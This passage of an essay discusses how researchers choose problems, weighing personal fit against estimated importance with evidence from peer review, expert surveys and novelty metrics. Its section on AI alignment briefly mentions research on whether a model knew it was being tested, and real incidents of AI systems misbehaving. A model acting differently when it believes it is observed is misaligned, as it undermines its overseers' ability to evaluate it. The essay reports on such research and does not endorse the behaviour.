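Ranking finished papers is much easier than ranking problems one has never tried, because researchers who have finished a paper know whether the experiment worked and whether the main idea held up. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, luck explains most of the variation in citations between one physicist's papers. A researcher has seen some of that luck by the time a paper is finished, but none of it when choosing a problem.

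Authors also know all of their own papers well, whereas the statistician knows crop forecasting far better than resistance. Her overconfidence may therefore be larger for one problem than for the other, and if so, it won't cancel out when she compares them. It isn't obvious which problem she would favour. She might overrate herself on resistance because she hasn't met its difficulties yet, or underrate herself because she can't yet imagine having ideas about it.

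A researcher can rank her own papers correctly without knowing which topics suit her. If she expects one paper to receive more citations because its topic is fashionable, for example, she may well be right. The papers she ranks are also all on topics she chose, so the comparison leaves out most of the problems she would have been bad at. In a proper test, researchers would forecast their output on several unfamiliar problems and then work on ones assigned at random, so that the forecasts could be compared with their actual output.

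### Asking someone else

A supervisor or colleague doesn't share the statistician's wish to think well of herself, and *Flawed Self-Assessment* notes that other people sometimes predict a person's performance more accurately than the person does. But outside judgement is noisy too, as the two NeurIPS committees showed, and even professional methods of judging people are less accurate than psychologists used to think.

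Employers have used interviews and tests to predict job performance for about a century. Researchers who evaluate these methods can observe performance only in people who were hired. Those people's scores usually vary less than the scores of all applicants, which makes the correlation between score and performance look too low, so analysts adjusted the correlations upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that many of these adjustments were far too large, partly because many of the studies had tested existing employees whose employers hadn't used the test to select them. Their revision lowered the average correlation for tests of general cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42.

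These figures are corrected for errors in measuring performance, so the corrected 0.35 for self-ratings is a better comparison than the uncorrected 0.29. On that comparison, a good interview is only slightly more accurate than asking people how good they are. This holds only when people have no reason to lie, which is rarely true of job applicants. Interviews also predict who will do a given job best, which depends a lot on general ability. They aren't designed to show which of two problems suits one person better.

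An experienced supervisor may be more useful for that purpose, especially one who has watched many students start on each kind of problem and knows the early signs of a good match. The statistician should still ask what the supervisor stands to gain, since someone who needs help with a crop project has a reason to see a talent for crop research in her. It would be better to ask two people who have nothing to gain from her choice.

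Combining judgements can help more than finding a slightly better judge. If the statistician's opinion and a colleague's each correlate 0.3 with the truth and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two correlates about 0.41. Nobody has shown that these figures hold for match, but if they did, and match made up a fifth of the variation in productivity, an advantage of one standard deviation would be worth a factor of 1.20 in the shrinkage formula instead of 1.14. Either way, a strong feeling that one problem suits her better would justify only a small adjustment, at least until she has tried both.

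## How well can anyone tell which problems matter most?

The statistician's belief that antibiotic resistance matters more than crop forecasting is also an estimate, and the less accurate such estimates are, the more weight she should give to her fit. There is little direct evidence on how well people judge whole problems. The closest substitute comes from expert reviews of research proposals and papers, because others can later compare the reviewers' judgments with how the work turned out.

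### Do reviewers predict which projects will succeed?

At the NIH, panels of scientists score grant applications. The agency converts each score into a percentile, with 0 as the best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether these percentiles predicted the results of 137,215 funded grants. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

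The adjustment matters because a panel could look perceptive just by favouring applicants with strong records. Before Li and Agha adjusted for those records, the difference in citations was 20%, so roughly three-quarters of the panels' predictive power came from something other than the records. The link between scores and citations was also steepest among the best-scored grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, compared with 16% fewer in the top 5%.

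Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If a funder could afford half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and let the agency draw lots among them.

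The two analyses use the same data and largely agree on the facts. An average difference of 15% is worth having for an agency that spends billions, but it is small compared with the differences between individual grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations and the median grant only 116, because a few very successful grants pulled up the average. Both analyses leave out rejected applications, and panels probably do better when they judge the full range of proposals, including those with serious flaws.

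A panel score one standard deviation better predicts about 1.17 times as many citations. On the earlier estimates of match and self-knowledge, an increase of one standard deviation in a researcher's own sense of fit predicts a factor of 1.07 to 1.14. So among good projects in one field, a panel's opinion of the project seems to deserve slightly more weight than the researcher's opinion of how well it suits her, but neither deserves much. This comparison is rough, and it favours judgements of importance because NIH reviewers also consider the applicant's skill and the proposed methods.

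### What happens when two committees judge the same papers?

Citations are an imperfect measure of value, so it also helps to know whether experts agree. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2014, sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed on 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

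Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later split the reviewers' scores into three parts: the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw, each reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and that paper. After removing harshness, they found that about half of the remaining variation in a typical reviewer's scores was opinion that the paper's other reviewers didn't share.

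The 23% disagreement rate mentioned earlier comes from 2021, when the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers after the conference had grown more than fivefold. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) calculated that one committee would have rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. If decisions had been random, the figure would have been 77%.

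The committees agreed least about the very best papers. One chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Committees chose highlights partly for broad appeal, and judgments of broad appeal may be unusually subjective. Still, someone looking for the single most important problem faces a similar difficulty, because she has to separate the best option from several that are nearly as good.

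Some of the disagreement was less serious than it looks. When NeurIPS asked the people who oversaw the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee found a real problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof.

The two committees' average final scores in 2021 correlated 0.59. If both committees were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each one's scores would correlate √0.59, or about 0.77, with the quality they were trying to measure. The real correlation is probably lower, because reviewers who have similar training and have read the same papers also make some of the same mistakes.

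Even that ceiling applies to quality as the field sees it, and later impact is harder to predict. Among 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, the correlation between review scores and citations seven years later was only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

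That may not contradict Li and Agha's finding that panels did best among the strongest proposals. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' sample of strong NIH grants was only about 0.09, and 414 papers are too few to distinguish a correlation that small from zero. Reviewers at both institutions may have had the same weak ability to rank good work.

### Why a whole problem is harder to judge

NIH panels compare projects within one field, and the percentiles only rank an application against others that the same panel reviewed. A panel on heart disease therefore never has to decide whether its subject matters more than immunology. The statistician choosing between resistance and crops has to compare fields, and the NIH data don't measure how well anyone can do that.

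People learn less from experience when they judge problems than when they judge papers. A reviewer can look up a paper's citations after a few years, but a problem may take decades to solve or turn out to be a dead end, so a researcher could misjudge the importance of her field for her whole career and never find out.

Results also spill over into other fields. Private firms, not the grant recipients, hold most of the patents that build on NIH research. Spillovers make a problem's value harder to estimate and usually narrow the gaps between problems. Suppose a year of work on resistance is worth 100 units and a year on crops is worth 1. If the statistical methods a researcher develops for crops also help resistance researchers 5% as much as a year of direct work would, her year on crops is worth 1 + 5 = 6 units. Few people would foresee a 5% spillover, but it reduces the gap from a hundredfold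 to about seventeenfold.

The marginal value of working on a problem depends on who else takes it up. If a respected ranking puts one problem first and two hundred researchers move to it, the next researcher to join them adds less than the ranking implied. To judge a problem's marginal value over the next five years, a researcher has to predict what others will do as well as what the science will yield.

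### How experts rate alignment agendas

AI alignment has all of these difficulties in an extreme form. Much of the research is meant for systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can count the disasters it prevents. People who want to rank research agendas have therefore mostly had to ask experts.

The most detailed attempt comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 53 did so. Each chose broad categories that matched their expertise and then said how far they agreed with two statements about the areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

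- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows some of the results.

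| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
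| Debate between AI systems | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of their world) | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (taking a network's mechanisms apart) | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The exact ranks mean very little. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 1, the area would have tied for fourteenth. No area in the top three or bottom three had more than four raters, as one would expect if chance had pushed areas with few raters to both ends of the list.

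The raters also disagreed strongly about some areas. The variance in importance ratings was 0.38 for detecting hidden abilities but 2.95 for feature and circuit analysis, where the maximum possible with seven raters is about 4.6. With that much disagreement, seven other raters could easily have given feature and circuit analysis an average below 3 or above 4.

Some problems would remain even with a larger sample. Raters chose their own categories, and many were invited because they had published in one of the areas, so comparing two areas often means comparing the enthusiasm of two different groups. All but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. This could reflect real opportunities, as O'Brien and colleagues think, or people's tendency to believe in their own work. The researchers couldn't check which, because the responses were anonymous.

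They also concluded that experts preferred practical evaluation to theory. Experts did score practical evaluation higher, but the tractability question asked about measurable progress within two years, which puts long-term theory at a disadvantage.

For a researcher weighing importance against fit, the biggest limitation is that the scale measures agreement rather than value. Someone could strongly agree that two areas would significantly reduce severe harm while believing that one was a hundred times as valuable as the other. The top score is 4.6 times the bottom one, but the top area isn't necessarily worth 4.6 times as much.

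In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 24 risks over several rounds (the Delphi method). According to MIT Sloan, the ratings covered 2025 to 2030 and compared business as usual with a scenario in which organisations take more precautions. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for several even with pragmatic precautions. Researchers need more than a list of risks to choose a problem, because a serious risk may offer little useful research for one more person to do.

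The other exercise, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, presents an agenda that the security company Irregular wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. Its most important priorities differ from its most cost-effective ones, and many of the most important are also among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents similarly rated access controls for AI models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability.

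### How leading groups changed their minds

Interpretability is a rare field in which we can see experts revise their own judgements. For years, many researchers believed that large networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

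In a 2025 progress update listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made them a lower priority. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and toward problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, measuring progress by experiments on stand-in tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being tested.

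Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is becoming riskier. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to find out why.

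Two months earlier, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had moved in the opposite direction. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had misread its early evidence for tangled neurons. In one well-studied image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata concluded that researchers can study networks directly and that the outlook for understanding them is far better than he had feared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

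These reversals don't all show that the original judgements were wrong. Lindsey's reasons are largely about changes in the world, such as incidents the team could hardly have investigated before they happened. DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders is closer to a failed prediction. The groups changed their minds about methods and timing, but still believe it is important to understand what AI systems are doing. Beliefs about broad goals may well be more stable than beliefs about particular agendas.

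The survey also gives some reason to trust expert opinion. Months before DeepMind announced its broader change, raters had placed applied interpretability 13th and feature and circuit analysis 60th, and both companies later moved in that direction. This is a single success, and it may stop counting as one if Cammarata is right. No area had more than eight raters, and some raters may have worked for the groups that changed course.

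### How far should importance outweigh fit?

One response to all this noise is to choose mainly by fit. Another is that problems differ so much in importance that even a poor estimate should decide. The shrinkage formula shows when each is right. It reduces a stated gap of K to K^(r²), so the gap outweighs a fit advantage of F when

K > F^(1/r²)

F is her advantage, reduced to allow for her own errors. The table gives the stated gap in importance at which she should stop choosing by fit.

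| Correlation of her belief with the truth (r) | Fit advantage of 1.2 | Fit advantage of 1.5 | Fit advantage of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 5.1 times | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 7.6 times | 90 times | 2,200 times |

A modest gap in importance is enough to outweigh fit if her judgement is good, but if it is poor, the required gap depends heavily on the size of her fit advantage. Typical fit advantages are probably 1.2 to 1.5 before shrinkage, so the left-hand column is the most relevant for most people. For them, a gap they believe is tenfold would be enough even at r = 0.3.

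The dispute is largely about whether large, real gaps in importance between problems are common. The case for large gaps relies on treating importance as a product, as 80,000 Hours' framework does. It multiplies how much good a solution would do, how far research could help and how few researchers work on the problem. A problem that is ten times better on each of the three is then a thousand times better. Errors in the three estimates multiply too, but they partly cancel if they are independent. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 3, the product is typically off by 3^√3, or about 7. An error of that size could easily reverse a threefold gap but would rarely reverse a thousandfold one.

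The case against large gaps between problems is that the three factors tend to offset each other. Important problems with promising questions attract researchers, which lowers the value of adding another, and spillovers narrow the remaining gap. People who build long chains of estimates also tend to make the same mistake at several steps, for instance by being optimistic about everything in their own field. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the largest gaps its own scores imply.

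The argument for large gaps between problems is strongest for broad areas, where part of the difference comes from facts people can check. The number of deaths from a disease and the number of laboratories working on it are easier to estimate than the promise of a research idea. A researcher who finds a several-hundredfold gap of this kind should usually choose the area it favors, even if the rest of her estimate is poor.

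Alignment agendas mostly aim to prevent the same disasters, so the size of those disasters does not help a researcher choose between agendas. They differ in how likely they are to work, how soon they would help and who else is pursuing them. Experts have disagreed about these questions and revised their answers within a year or two. An estimate that one respectable agenda is two or three times as valuable as another is therefore weak grounds for giving up a clear advantage in fit. Nanda and colleagues made comparative advantage one of their criteria for choosing problems.

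Some agendas could still be worth nothing or do harm, and no advantage in fit makes up for that. Experts may be more useful for spotting these agendas than for ranking the rest, since the NeurIPS reviewers predicted impact better among weak papers than among strong ones. If several well-informed people who don't work on an agenda can't see how its success would make AI safer, a researcher should take that more seriously than a ten-place difference in a survey ranking.

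## Do novel topics repay the risk?

Expert reviewers are better at spotting poor work than at picking out the best, so they may be of little help with a topic that nobody has tried. A novel topic is new to the whole field, whereas a pivot may be new only to the researcher. Suppose the statistician is thinking of forecasting how resistance spreads with methods that others developed for crop diseases, and nobody knows whether the methods will transfer. In *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), an economic model of how researchers choose questions, the same effort is less likely to yield an answer when the question is further from existing knowledge. Whether she should take on the topic depends on how much more valuable a success would be and on who bears the consequences of failure.

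### Rare combinations of journals

Most measures of novelty start from a paper's reference list. If a paper cites two journals that researchers rarely cite together, it has probably combined ideas from areas that seldom meet. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this idea to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists in a given year. Then they shuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number that each paper made and received, to see how often the pair would appear together by chance. The score for a pair is

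z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The score is positive when a pair of journals is more common than expected by chance, and negative when it is rarer. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* but −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with thirty references contains hundreds of pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper by its median z, which describes the bulk of its combinations, and its 10th-percentile z, which describes the more unusual ones. They counted a paper as having an unusual element if its 10th-percentile z was below zero. The table gives the share of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, judged by citations over eight years.

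| Bulk of the combinations | Unusual element | Hit rate | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | Yes | 9.11% | 6.7% |
| More conventional half | No | 5.82% | 44% |
| Less conventional half | Yes | 5.33% | About a quarter |
| Less conventional half | No | 2.05% | About a quarter |

The papers most likely to become hits were mostly conventional with a small unusual element. Hit rates peaked at the 85th to 95th percentile of conventionality, and at every level of conventionality, papers with an unusual element were hits more often. On this evidence, the statistician would do best to write a paper that is firmly about resistance and borrows one thing from crop science. The pattern may also explain part of the pivot penalty, since Hill and colleagues found that large pivots tend to produce unusual combinations without the conventional base.

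But the "less conventional" papers were rarely radical. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z above 99.5 and fewer than 3% had one below zero, so the typical combinations in nearly all of the less conventional half were still more common than chance would predict. The comparison shows that a little novelty goes with success, but it provides almost no evidence about radical work.

The size of a field also affects the scores. If the number of papers citing both journals doubles, and the number expected by chance doubles too, z rises by about 40%. Papers on popular topics therefore tend to look more conventional, and they also have more potential readers to cite them. Uzzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked within each of 243 fields, which partly addresses this problem, but a single field can contain both crowded and neglected topics.

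These figures also leave out unpublished failures. Among papers with a conventional base, those with an unusual element were 1.57 times as likely to be hits. A project with an unusual element is therefore more likely to produce a hit only if it is published at least 64% as often as one without (5.82 ÷ 9.11). That seems likely for a project that borrows one method from elsewhere, but much less certain for one that depends entirely on an untested idea. Foster and colleagues also thought the citations from this second kind of project too few to justify the risk.

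### Slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter definition and looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) explains that they also accounted for the difficulty of each new pair, judging the distance between two journals by the other journals that papers cite alongside them. A paper that joins two branches of chemistry for the first time thus counts as less novel than one that joins chemistry and linguistics.

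Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 1,056,936 papers from 2001 and tracked their later citations. Novel papers had more variable outcomes than other papers. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and they typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (average citations per recent paper) than expected. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) summarises the result as fewer citations soon after publication but more after several years.

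The delay could arise because few people know enough about both areas to use the work right away. Publishing in less prominent journals would also slow its discovery. In either case, counting citations over a short period makes novel work look worse than it is, and even the eight years that Uzzi and colleagues allowed may be too few.

Slow recognition hurts the researcher even when the work is certain to succeed eventually. If the statistician has a three-year contract, a paper that people begin to cite in year six will do little to get her the next job. A department that ranks applicants by recent citations or by journal would put her behind an equally good colleague with a conventional topic.

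### Do evaluators mark novel work down?

NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary of the same research, describes evaluators as often too cautious about unusual work. Citation records are weak evidence for that, because editors at leading journals might have rejected novel papers for good reasons. Comparing how evaluators treat novel and ordinary proposals before anyone knows the results would give better evidence.

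Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real competition for research funds at a US medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases, and 142 evaluators each scored the likely impact of 15 proposals from 1 to 10. The organisers assigned proposals to evaluators at random and hid everyone's names. A librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured its novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles.

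After adjustment for topic, format and the applicant's record, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score, which makes sense because a proposal has to offer something new.

Because evaluators were randomly assigned, the study can show how the same proposal fares with different evaluators. Those closest to the subject gave scores about one point lower than those furthest from it. But novelty cannot be randomly assigned to a proposal, so the result for novelty is a correlation. Without adjustments, the score gap associated with novelty was only 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which chance could easily explain.

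Boudreau and colleagues argue that a hidden cause is unlikely because their adjustments explain nearly as much of the variation as a separate term for each proposal would. The small sample weakens this argument. They had the necessary data for only 689 scores, or roughly 49 proposals at about 14 scores each. A model with a separate adjustment for each keyword could account for most of the differences between 49 proposals even if the keywords were irrelevant. The experiment gives some reason to think that evaluators dislike very novel proposals, but the estimate of 2.67 points is too fragile to rely on. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that highly novel proposals may have worse prospects on average.

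A much larger survey had broadly similar results. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. They cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was novel, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Social scientists tolerated risk more than life scientists did. The survey invited authors of 121,640 preprints, so most people didn't reply, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions.

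Expected impact depends on probability as well as value, so evaluators can reasonably prefer probable ideas. The preference becomes a mistake when they give too little weight to how valuable an improbable idea would be if it worked. Neither study shows that evaluators make this mistake, because that would require knowing how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

### Do the indices measure novelty?

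A reference list is only a rough guide to what is new in a paper. A paper that introduces a radically new method for a familiar problem may cite the usual journals, and one that applies a standard method in an unusual place may look very original. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023), in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, point out that citation-based measures of novelty overlap with measures of interdisciplinarity. "Novel" papers could therefore be slow to gain recognition partly because they fall between disciplines.

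People also leave out sources that influenced them and cite others that didn't. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* mentions a study in which 30% of patents that drew on scientific literature cited none of it.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of index. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) starts from the same journal-pair scores but examines disruption. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. Papers were most likely to be disruptive when most of their combinations were atypical, whereas Uzzi and colleagues found the most hits among mixed papers. So the best mixture for attracting citations may be too conventional to change a field's direction. However, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, describes an unresolved dispute over what the disruption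 index shows about the course of innovation.

Several recent projects have compared novelty measures with expert opinion. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) used papers that experts had tagged as novel in various ways. A new measure based on the papers' text was positively associated with all of these tags, while the results for the journal-pair score were less favourable. The researchers were testing their own measure against a competitor, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

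The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a competition that UK Research and Innovation's metascience unit launched in September 2025, came closer to that. More than 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams built tools to predict the ratings (Anajama, 2026, *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*). The experts had the full text of each paper, and the teams never saw the ratings (Demes, 2026, *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*). The winning tool uses a language model to read a paper and its references and assess how much the paper adds. Ben Steyn, who co-heads the metascience unit, concluded that software can detect the experts' shared opinion more reliably than an individual expert can.

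The competition had barely more than one expert per paper, so unless most experts rated several papers, many of the scores reflect one person's opinion. Even the winning tool may not have come very close to those scores.

Experts may also call a paper novel because they think it is good. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) looked at papers whose reviewers agreed on whether novelty was high or low. That rating matched the acceptance decision for 93.5% of papers when reviewers rated technical novelty and 97.0% when they rated empirical novelty. Papers with unanimous reviews are extreme cases, so the overlap is probably smaller for others. Still, a tool that reproduces experts' novelty ratings might mostly be detecting quality. The same doubt applies to the automated system in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026), which agreed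 with reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time when tested on 182 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

If experts' ratings mix novelty with quality, agreement with them can't show which index is right. A more useful test would be to follow the papers from the competition for ten years and compare the results with both the experts' ratings and the older indices. For now, the finding that a small unusual element is associated with more citations seems fairly solid as a description of published papers. The evidence on whether a very novel topic is worth the risk is much weaker.

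OpenAlex, a free database of research, is considering a novelty score for the papers it lists. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* mentions perverse incentives among the risks of such scores. If funders rewarded a score based on references, for instance, authors could raise it by citing a few journals from distant fields.

### Why careers favour caution

Scientists may have good reason to avoid novel topics even if these are worth more on average. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, start from the fact that hiring committees and funders can see a scientist's results but not how hard she worked or how much risk she took. If she has nothing to show after three years, she may have taken a sensible risk that failed or simply been idle. Rewarding publications gives scientists a reason to work hard, but it also punishes those whose risks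 fail to pay off.

They illustrate this with a model in which a scientist chooses her effort e and her project's risk r, each between 0 and 1. She gets a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and that result is worth r on average, so riskier projects fail more often but are more valuable when they succeed. Her expected output is

e × r × (1 − r)

Output per scientist is highest at full effort and r = ½, where it equals 0.25. But scientists in the model dislike effort and uncertain rewards. When they collectively choose how to reward results, they settle on a fairly even distribution, take less risk, put in somewhat less effort and produce about 0.203 each, 19% below the maximum.

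Much larger rewards for major discoveries would bring output back to 0.25, but Gross and Bergstrom show that scientists would be worse off because more of them would earn little after an honest failure. If the community could observe effort, it could pay everyone who worked as agreed the same amount whatever they found, and scientists would have no reason to avoid risk.

The 19% comes from invented numbers, so it is not an estimate for real science. The model also assumes that all scientists are alike and that each has only one project, whereas a real researcher can run a safe project alongside a risky one. Its main point doesn't depend on those details. A funder that asks for bold proposals but judges applicants by their past publications discourages boldness, though it may have no better way to tell who has been working.

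*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with comparable scientists funded by NIH grants. HHMI supports scientists for longer than the NIH does, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific plans. The HHMI scientists produced more hits and also more flops.

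The flops make it more plausible that the funding changed how people worked. If HHMI had merely picked better scientists, we would expect more hits and fewer flops. But someone who publishes more papers tends to have more of both without taking extra risk, and HHMI scientists may also have gained from the award's prestige. A blogger at Nintil calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true, and doubts that the model would scale, because HHMI funds a narrow elite. The study is reasonable evidence that patient funding can help outstanding scientists take useful risks, but it doesn't show that ordinary researchers with ordinary grants would benefit from taking the same risks.

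### The researcher's return and the field's

A topic can be bad for a researcher's career but good for the field. Suppose the statistician could spend three years on a safe question about resistance or on a novel attempt to borrow methods from crop disease. The field benefits in proportion to the value of what she finds, but her career benefits less than proportionally because she can hold only one job, however valuable the result. In the table, the benefit to her career is the square root of the value to the field.

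| | Safe topic | Novel topic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 20% |
| Value to the field if it succeeds | 10 | 100 |
| Expected value to the field | 8 | 20 |
| Benefit to her career if it succeeds | 3.2 | 10 |
| Expected benefit to her career | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The novel topic is worth two and a half times as much to the field, but it leaves her about a fifth worse off on average. The field can also spread its risk. If ten researchers each took a different novel topic, and their chances were independent, there would be an 89% chance of at least one success, though each researcher would still have an 80% chance of ending up with nothing.

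A small reward for failure would change her choice. If she received 0.66 units of credit for trying the novel topic and failing, the two topics would be equally good for her career. But people who announced an ambitious project and then did very little would receive the same credit, which is the difficulty Gross and Bergstrom describe.

The example depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of success. If the real chance were below 8%, the novel topic would be worse for the field as well. Few people can tell a 7% chance from a 20% one before they start, so a researcher who takes a risk with her career can't assume that it is worth taking for the field's sake.

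The two returns also differ for reasons other than risk. A published failure helps other researchers but brings her little credit. Others are also less likely to be racing her to a result on a novel topic, so the field is less likely to have got it without her. The private return to novel work can also be too high, for instance when a journal accepts a paper because it is surprising but nobody ever finds a use for it.

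Even a researcher who cares only about impact has to think about her career, because she needs a job to do later work. Suppose the statistician can stay in research only if this project succeeds. Let F be the value of her later work minus the value of what her replacement would do. The safe topic is then worth 8 + 0.8F to the field and the novel topic 20 + 0.2F, so the safe topic is better if F is more than 20. If her replacement would be nearly as good, F is small and she should take the risk. A tenured professor keeps her job either way, so she can ignore F and compare 20 with 8.

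## When should a researcher take the problem that suits them less?

A researcher who considers only her own output should take the problem that suits her less when her advantage in fit on the other problem is below the break-even ratio. But her choice can also affect other people, because she may fill a post that somebody else could have had or join a field that already has too many researchers. She can therefore sometimes add more to total output by working where she would achieve less herself.

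### Two people and two jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains this with two people, Carlie and Dave, who can each do research or outreach. The table shows how many units of impact each would have in each role.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for everyone, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. Neither needs to think about the other.

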